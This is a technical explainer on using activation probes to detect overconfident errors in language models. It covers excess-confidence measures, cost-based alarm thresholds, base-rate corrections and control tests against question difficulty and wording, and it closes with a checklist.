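*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports that in one part of a confidence test, 83 of the 168 answers scored as errors were correct. The grader had rejected them for differences in notation, such as giving the formula for the golden ratio where the key had its name. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn which answers use unusual notation. Checking for this by regrading a sample of the positive examples by hand takes little work. A random sample of all answers would be less useful because it would contain few positives.

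### From error probability to excess confidence

To turn the error probability into a measure of overconfidence, subtract the corresponding success probability from the stated confidence c:

excess = c − (1 − e) = c + e − 1.

| Stated confidence | Error probability from the probe | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.15 | +0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

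Error probability and excess confidence can rank answers differently. The answer stated at 0.80 with an error probability of 0.20 is more likely to be wrong than the one stated at 0.99, but its confidence is right, while the other is overconfident by 0.14. Error probability is more useful for choosing which answers a reviewer should check, and excess confidence for finding which stated figures need correcting.

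The estimated error probability has to depend on the stated confidence. Suppose that among answers with similar activations, half are stated at 0.80 confidence, of which 20% are wrong, and half at 0.98, of which 2% are wrong. The model is calibrated at both levels. A probe that can't distinguish the two levels outputs 0.11 for every answer, which gives an apparent excess of −0.09 for the first half and +0.09 for the second. Adding the stated confidence to the probe's inputs would fix this. The developer should also train on answers at every confidence level, since training only on confident answers gives the probe no information about the others.

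Another approach is to train the probe on the difference between confidence and outcome, which equals the excess confidence when averaged over similar answers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, with the sign reversed. The training target for each option is 1 minus the model's probability if the option is correct, and 0 minus that probability if it isn't. The method then adds the probe's estimates to the model's probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. On held-out MMLU questions, this reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 18.5% to 3.3% and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%.

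Miao and colleagues call a negative difference overconfidence. They mistakenly write that a perfectly calibrated model has a difference of zero on every option, when only its average difference is zero. If a calibrated model gives an option 90%, the difference is +0.1 the nine times out of ten that the option is correct and −0.9 the one time it is wrong. Only a model that is always certain and always right would have a difference of zero on every option. The mistake doesn't affect their training, because a probe fitted by squared error learns to predict the average difference.

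Their probe underestimates the size of the excess because they add a penalty on large outputs, λ times the squared output, to keep corrections small. If the average difference for some pattern of activations is d, the best output is d/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, a true excess of 0.30 would appear as 0.24. This hardly matters for choosing among four options, but a developer who wants to report how overconfident a response is should leave the penalty out or correct for it.

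### Whether the excess deserves the name

A working probe is evidence of miscalibration, provided the answers all have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each answer. If 10% of the answers were wrong in every group that the activations could define, the probe couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC on new answers would be 0.5. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 means that the error rate isn't 10% in all of these groups, so the model isn't multicalibrated for them. If the stated confidences vary, the inference fails, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes more errors at 80% than at 99%.

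Many researchers would not call this overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models guess an author's age, defines overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy over a set of trials. By that definition, the model with 900 right answers out of 1,000 is not overconfident. The probe finds that confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.08 in one half of the model's answers and falls short by 0.08 in the other, so it would be just as accurate to say that the probe detects underconfidence.

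It may also be unfair to blame a model for overconfidence that a probe detects. Suppose an assistant studies thousands of recordings of a doctor and finds that long pauses predict wrong diagnoses. After a long pause, the doctor is overconfident in the sense that she is wrong more often than her stated confidence implies. But we would blame her only if she could have noticed the pauses and learned what they meant. Similarly, the developer fits the probe to thousands of graded answers, but the model may never have had that feedback or any way to use the signal when it states its confidence.

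Several features of the excess support calling it overconfidence. It compares a stated probability with a success probability, has a sign, and can be zero for a wrong answer or positive for a right one. The information also comes from the model's own processing of the question, not from an answer key. Readers who see "90%" on answers from the riskier half will find them wrong more often than the figure implies, whoever is at fault.

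I would separate the two claims, but a report needs one word for each.

"Overconfident by 0.08, according to this probe" is a fair description of a response because it identifies the information behind the figure. "Overconfident" alone suggests that the model should have known better, which the probe doesn't establish. The raw label can be described in plainer terms. In *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues sort factual errors by how often the model repeats its answer, and call the model's state confident or uncertain.

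### Confident errors in financial questions

A probe trained on answers of all confidence levels can be useful on confident ones. *Confidently Wrong* trained linear probes to predict whether any answer was right, then tested them on the confident answers. The questions come from FinQA and TAT-QA and require the model to calculate a figure, such as a growth rate, from a company's financial filings. An answer counts as confident if eight resampled answers all match it, so confidence here means agreement, not a stated probability.

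On FinQA, between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong:

| | All answers right | Answers that are confident | Confident answers that are wrong | Probe's AUROC on confident answers | Best single baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The baselines were token probabilities and the model's own judgment when asked whether its answer was true. Across both sets of questions, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.77, and the best baselines' ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. The probes' advantage is well established only on FinQA. TAT-QA had 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and the difference there could be due to chance for two of the three models.

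Much of the signal was present before the model began to answer. Probes that read only the question and the filing reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers. Including the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. As with Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe, a high score may often reflect a hard question rather than an error in the answer.

The probes' advantage also depended on the type of error. In the most common confident errors, the model found the right figures but calculated wrongly. The probes separated these errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for a trained combination of the baselines. The probes had no consistent advantage on answers that were wrong by a factor of 10, or by another power of ten that the grading rules didn't allow as a difference in units.

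These scores are modest, but they can save reviewers a lot of work. The probe ranked Qwen's confident FinQA answers from most to least suspicious. In the top 5%, 79% of the answers were wrong, but these made up only 17% of the errors. Reviewing the top 30% would catch 60% of the errors, and 45% of the answers reviewed would be wrong.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how high the error probability must be before the monitor raises an alarm, and the answer depends on costs. Let A be the cost of flagging a right answer and B the cost of missing a wrong one. Flagging an answer costs (1 − e)A on average and leaving it alone costs eB, so flagging is better when

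e > A / (A + B).

If a false alarm wastes $10 of an analyst's time and a missed error costs $90, the threshold is 0.10. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

Which of their interventions is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with acting on Qwen's first five tokens, acting on the last token corrects about 200 more wrong answers but marks down about 220 more right ones. Acting on the last token is better if a misleading "yes" does clearly more harm than an undeserved "no", even though acting on the first five tokens gives better ECE and AUROC.

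A threshold chosen this way works only while the probe's outputs are real error probabilities, and a change in the base rate spoils them. Suppose 20% of confident answers were wrong in training, which is odds of 1:4, but only 4% are wrong in use, which is odds of 1:24. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same to the probe, the correction is

true odds of error = probe's odds × (odds of error in use / odds of error in training).

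Here the probe's odds are six times too high. An output of 0.10, or odds of 1:9, corresponds to true odds of 1:54, a risk of less than 2%. To flag answers with a real risk of 10%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.40. Keeping the old threshold would give reviewers many false alarms. In Li and colleagues' results, about 68% of the answers marked down at Qwen's last token were wrong. If only 4% of confident answers were wrong, and the method marked down the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, that figure would fall to 24%.

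A change in the other direction is more dangerous. If 4% of the probe's training answers were wrong but 20% are wrong in use, an output of 0.10 corresponds to a true error probability of 0.40. An answer stated at 90% confidence would seem to have no excess confidence when its true excess is 0.30.

This is likely to happen as models improve, because developers run out of questions that models get wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, warn that a probe trained on easy questions may overestimate confidence on hard ones. To create more errors, they damaged a copy of the model, either by randomly disabling parts of its attention layers or by training it to forget some of what it knew. They trained the probe on the damaged copy and applied it to the original. On hard science questions, these probes were notably better calibrated than ones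 trained on the undamaged model, with little loss on easy questions.

Some training methods change the base rate on purpose. *Confidently Wrong* gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, as if half of all answers were wrong. This doesn't harm the ranking, but the outputs need the same correction before anyone compares them with a cost threshold or a stated confidence. About 30% of Qwen's FinQA answers were wrong, so an output of 60% corresponds to about a 39% chance of error.

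The correction can't repair a probe when the activations change with the task. Moving a probe from FinQA to TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below the baselines that needed no activations. A developer then needs graded answers from the new task. Even where the probe still ranks answers well, the developer needs to grade a random sample of confident answers, including those the probe didn't flag, to estimate the new base rate. With 300 graded answers and an error rate near 4%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

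## Test what the probe responds to

A probe can predict the confident-and-wrong label well without detecting overconfidence. Confident errors are more common on some questions than on others, and in many test sets wrong answers are worded differently from right ones. A probe trained on the label may learn these patterns, or it may respond to any error or to any high confidence. A developer can test each explanation by comparing answers that differ in only one respect, and should decide beforehand which results would count against the claim that the probe detects overconfidence.

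### Separate errors from confidence

Take the earlier model that is confident in 500 of 1,000 answers and gets 100 of those wrong, and suppose it also gets 250 of the 500 unsure answers wrong. One probe detects errors perfectly but has no information about confidence. Another detects confidence perfectly but has no information about errors. Their AUROCs would be:

| Comparison | Error probe | Confidence probe |
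|---|---|---|
| Confident errors against all other answers | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Confident errors against confident right answers | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Confident errors against unsure errors | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both probes score fairly well in the first row, although each lacks half the information it needs. A probe that detects the combination should also score well above 0.5 in the other two rows.

Training a probe only on confident answers leaves out the third comparison, so the probe may well detect errors rather than overconfidence. This matters less if every answer has the same stated confidence, because the answers most likely to be wrong are then also the most overconfident.

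When stated confidence varies, a probe can detect errors well in a model that isn't overconfident. Suppose a model states 95% on 500 answers and gets 25 wrong, and states 60% on another 500 and gets 200 wrong. It is calibrated at both levels. A probe that gives every 60% answer the same score, and every 95% answer the same lower score, detects errors with an AUROC of 0.75 overall but only 0.5 within each level. The developer should therefore calculate the AUROC separately at each level of stated confidence.

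AUROC measures only ranking, so the size of the gap needs a separate check. Suppose the probe flags 200 new answers, each given with 90% confidence. If 150 are right, the stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high. If 180 are right, the stated confidence matches the accuracy, and the result counts against the claim that the probe finds overconfidence.

Testing a probe on wrong answers alone is also useful. In their study of error correction, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own trivia answers, and it classified 68% of the wrong ones as correct. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted which errors the model would classify this way, with an AUROC of 0.958. A combination of stated confidence and token probabilities reached only 0.715. Every answer in this test was wrong, so the probe can't have succeeded by detecting errors. It predicted how the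 model would later classify its answer, which is closer to confidence than to correctness.

### Substitute other answers

A developer can also change the answer and see whether the internal signal changes with the answer's correctness. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Wired for Overconfidence* to look for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that cause overconfidence. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the true one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how the confidence changed.

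Their measure is the average logit of six high confidence figures, such as 80 and 90, minus the average logit of six low ones, such as 10 and 20. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. A fall of 1 in the measure divides the odds of a high figure against a low one by about 2.7, and a fall of 8.5 divides them by about 5,000.

They then selected the confident wrong answers for which this signal fell sharply when the true answer replaced them. They used these cases to estimate how much each attention head and each MLP block contributed to the signal. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In Qwen, nearly all of the ten largest contributors were MLP blocks in the last third of the network, and eight of the ten found on one question set were also found on the other two. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more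 than 500,000, removed 79% of the signal on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

It would be natural to conclude that these components make the model overconfident in false answers. But the selection method can't establish that, because the true answer differs from the model's answer in more than its truth. It is also an answer that the model didn't give. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen and PopQA by substituting other answers:

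| Answer substituted for the model's own | Change in confidence signal | Top ten components shared with the original search |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer under another name | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Distractor of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the signal 91% as much as the true answer did, and the search found the same ten components. The effects were this close even though the researchers had chosen these cases because the true answer lowered the signal, which should have favored a larger fall for the true answer. They conclude that the components write the model's confidence in the answer it has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

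That conclusion is well supported for Qwen on PopQA, so "overconfidence" is too narrow a name for what the components produce. A model normally gives the answer it considers most likely, so it is reasonable for its confidence to fall when that answer is replaced with any other. The same components might produce warranted confidence when the answer is right. The original search couldn't test this because it used only wrong answers. A developer could repeat the search on confident right answers, replacing each with a plausible wrong one. If the search found the same components, they would be responsible for confidence in general.

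The researchers also ran the search on an opposite group, wrong answers where substituting the true answer raised the confidence signal. None of the top ten components from this search matched the original ten. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original set is specific to overconfident answers. The comparison does show that the result depends on how confidence responds to the substitution, but it can't separate unwarranted from warranted confidence because both groups consist entirely of wrong answers.

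They also used the same cases to search for the components that help Qwen retrieve the answer itself. The overlap they report between the top ten components for confidence and the top ten for retrieval works out to three shared components, which supports their view that confidence and factual knowledge use mostly different components. The confidence search was fairly stable, with six to eight of the original ten components remaining when they reworded the request for confidence.

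A larger model's confidence in a substituted answer can depend on how plausible the answer is. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions. Its average stated confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers, 0.12 for answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 0.06 for unrelated ones. The questions were the same for all three kinds of answer, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gaps. Comparing the substituted answers with Gemma's own is harder, because the prompt called the substitutes "the candidate's answer" and Gemma's own "your answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing who an answer is attributed to affects confidence by itself. *Wired for Overconfidence* avoids this problem by placing every substitute in the model's own turn of the conversation.

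### Compare the result with a constant forecast

Some researchers support a claim about overconfidence by changing a model's activations and showing that calibration improves. Zhao and colleagues did this in two ways. In ablation, they replaced the output of each of the ten components with its average from prompts containing the true answer. In steering, they subtracted a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the average difference between the original and substituted prompts. They applied the same change to every answer, right or wrong.

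The results need a baseline. A useful one is a model that states its base rate, b, on every answer. As noted earlier, this gives an ECE of zero without helping a user find the errors, and the Brier score is b(1 − b). These are the results on PopQA, with the constant forecasts added by calculation:

| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
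| Llama, steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Constant forecast of 20% (calculated) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Constant forecast of 17% (calculated) | 0 | 0.141 |

Ablation reduces Llama's ECE by 97%, more than any other treatment. But its Brier score is about what Llama would get by stating 20% confidence on every question. Ablation seems to have made the confidence correct on average while removing most of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Steering at strength 0.5 leaves an ECE more than three times as high as ablation does, but its Brier score is better than the constant forecast's, so the confidence must still contain some information about individual answers.

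Qwen fails differently at strength 0.8. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0.170, which is what it would get by stating 0% confidence on every answer if 17% of its answers were right. Its ECE would then equal its accuracy, and so would its Brier score, since each right answer would have a squared error of 1 and each wrong one 0. Qwen would be underconfident on every right answer, yet its ECE would still be about a third of the original. Steering at strength 0.5 again beats the constant forecast, by 0.011.

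The base rates in these comparisons are inferred. Qwen's average stated confidence was 66.1%, and subtracting its ECE of 49.2 percentage points gives an accuracy of 16.9%, assuming its confidence was too high at every level. Llama's base rate is inferred from its ECE after temperature scaling, a standard correction that can lower high probabilities toward 50% but not below it. That ECE was 30.2 percentage points. If scaling moved nearly every probability to 50%, as it should for a model this overconfident, accuracy was about 50% minus 30.2 points, or 19.8%. The summary scores closely match what constant forecasts would produce, but they aren't enough to determine exactly what confidence the altered models stated.

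On MMLU, the comparison doesn't require an estimate of accuracy, because stating 50% on every question always gives a Brier score of 0.25. The squared difference is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. Steering lowered Qwen's score from 0.310 to 0.263 at best and reduced its ECE by a third, but its confidence was still less accurate than stating 50% throughout. Llama's best score was 0.242, slightly better than 0.25.

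Zhao and colleagues say they are not trying to outperform existing calibration methods. They present the interventions as causal evidence that these components affect confidence, and as a complement to methods that only adjust the final figures. In their comparison, Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to graded answers, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008, better than either intervention.

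The interventions show that the components affect what the model states, but the fall in ECE adds little evidence that they affect overconfidence in particular. When a model is right only a fifth of the time and states high confidence, almost anything that lowers its confidence will reduce ECE, including changes that lower it equally on right and wrong answers. It would be more informative to measure the change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers, as Li and colleagues did for probe-conditioned head intervention. The developer could also apply the same intervention to easy questions on which the model is already calibrated. If confidence falls just as far there, the intervention lowers confidence whether or not it is justified.

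### Control for the question

A probe can predict errors before there is an answer to judge. In Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), *No Answer Needed*, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They trained it on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, the AUROCs were:

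| | Trivia | Birth years | Locations of cities | Simple arithmetic | Mathematics word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Classifier using the question's text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.598 |

The probe generalized well to other factual questions and even to simple arithmetic, but on word problems it was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 across the six models. A developer who tested it only on factual questions could easily overestimate how well it generalizes.

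The second row comes from a classifier that had no access to the model's activations. A separate program converted each question into numbers representing its meaning, and the classifier used them to learn which questions each model tended to get wrong. On trivia, which it was trained on, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On birth years and cities, the probe did better for all six. A probe's high score on the kind of questions it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it uses anything beyond the question's text. An advantage over a text-only classifier on new subjects is stronger evidence.

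Some models wrote "I don't know" although the prompt called for an answer. The probe gave those questions lower scores, on average, than questions the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe therefore also measures a kind of confidence. But like the prompt-only forecasting probes, it can't distinguish one answer to a question from another.

Anyone claiming that a monitor judges responses should also train a question-only probe on the same data. If the full monitor does no better than that probe, the claim fails, and "difficulty monitor" would be a better name. *Confidently Wrong* showed with financial questions that most of a probe's signal can be present before the model starts to answer.

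*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways a probe can predict the label from the question alone. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can do well by recognizing history questions. If a test mixes two-option questions with open ones, a probe can predict success on the two-option questions, since guessing gets half of them right. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, correct answers that name his other fields count as errors, and a probe may learn which kinds of question have such keys.

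Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting this from the probe's performance. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the question alone gives 0.72, the remaining 0.08 is the estimated contribution of information about the model. Their formula acknowledges that this is an approximation. Information from the question and information about the model can overlap, and the subtraction then credits the overlap to the question. A small remainder is therefore a reason to doubt that the probe has information about the model, but it doesn't prove that the probe has none.

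Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. The developer samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer at the same stated confidence. The developer then picks one such pair at random for each question and counts how often the probe gives the wrong answer the higher score, with ties counting as half. A probe that responds only to the question ties every time and scores 50%. With 200 pairs, chance alone would produce a result between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a result of 55% would not support the claim.

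This is the most direct test of whether a monitor judges individual responses, because it holds both the question and the stated confidence fixed. It can't include questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way, which may be where a monitor is needed most. For those, a developer can compare questions with similar wording and subject matter, but this is a weaker control.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired right and wrong answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. It kept all the answers to a question in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't benefit from having seen the question before. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models. Differences in difficulty can't explain these scores, because every question supplied both right and wrong answers. However, the answers came with the question set,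 not from the models, so the results show that activations can separate true answers from false ones but not how well a probe would detect a model's own confident errors.

Where pairs are scarce, developers can instead control for the model's success rate on each question, estimated by repeated sampling. Kumaran and colleagues predicted whether an answer would change using Gemma's success rate, stated confidence, own check of the answer and token probabilities. Adding their probe to these signals raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. If adding a probe made no difference, the developer would have no evidence that it did more than combine signals already available.

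### Control for the wording

Right and wrong answers can differ in wording because of how researchers built the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. Four of its six datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. Without using the model, a simple measure of word overlap between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these datasets, HaluEval, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three.

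They discount any method that scores within 0.05 of the text measure on the same dataset. This is a sensible minimum, and they warn that a method beating the text measure by slightly more may still be relying on the same differences in wording. On the two datasets where models had written their answers freely, the text measure was no better than guessing. Two trained probes still reached about 0.91 on one of these, but all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other, so a probe's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another.

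The word-overlap measure uses the reference answer, which a monitor wouldn't have in practice. A developer should therefore also train an ordinary text classifier on the same questions, answers and labels as the probe. Kumaran and colleagues did this with 202 features: 100 based on the words in the question, 100 based on the words in the answer, and the length of each. In predicting whether Gemma would approve its own answer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.564 and the probe had 0.986, so wording features of this kind can't account for the probe's result.

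They have weaker evidence that the probe predicts which errors the model would correct. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.614 for predicting whether the new answer would be right. The text classifier scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right. If the two figures cover the same answers, the 0.03 difference would fail Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rule. The probe did much better when Gemma was correcting wrong answers supplied by the researchers, with AUROCs of at least 0.81.

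Another useful test is to reword the answers while keeping their meaning and stated confidence the same. If the probe's scores change substantially, that counts against the claim that it detects overconfidence. Cho and colleagues wrote five versions of each answer, and their probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on versions it hadn't seen. A probe using only answer length reached 0.54, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers reduced performance by 1.3%.

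Testing a probe on new datasets reveals cues that the developer didn't think to test. Cho and colleagues' probes, trained only on misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On HaluEval they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, but this is weak evidence that it detects correctness, because word overlap alone can reach 0.98 on that dataset.

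*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that both simple linear probes and more elaborate detectors were close to guessing outside their training data. It attributes this to their reliance on cues specific to a task or dataset. Poor transfer doesn't always mean that a probe relied on wording. Different subjects may require different probes, or one probe with more varied training. Cho and colleagues found that training on several datasets raised the average AUROC on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

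### Checklist

A probe that fails on new subjects may still be useful on the ones it was trained on, and one that detects only difficulty can still help decide which questions to send to a stronger model. But a probe that can't separate right from wrong answers at the same stated confidence hasn't been shown to detect overconfidence. The developer should run every check on answers that weren't used to train the probe or set its threshold.

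| The probe may respond to | What to run | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | Compare confident errors with unsure errors | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Any high confidence | Compare confident errors with confident right answers | AUROC near 0.5 |
| The level of stated confidence | Compare right and wrong answers with equal stated confidence | AUROC near 0.5 within each level, even if it is high overall |
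| Errors without excess confidence | Count the right answers among flagged responses at one stated level | The share right matches the stated confidence |
| Question difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, at equal stated confidence | The wrong answer gets the higher score in about half of the pairs |
| Information available before the answer | Train a question-only probe on the same data | The full probe does no better |
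| Surface wording | Train a text classifier on the same data, and reword the answers | The classifier does as well, or rewording changes the probe's scores |
| Confidence in whatever the model said | Substitute true, plausible wrong and unrelated answers, keeping the attribution fixed | All the substitutes have about the same effect |
| Cues specific to one dataset | Test on a new subject and a new question format | AUROC falls to about 0.5 |
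| A general reduction in confidence, if the developer changes activations | Compare the Brier score with a constant forecast at the base rate, and report right and wrong answers separately | The constant forecast does as well, or confidence falls equally on both |
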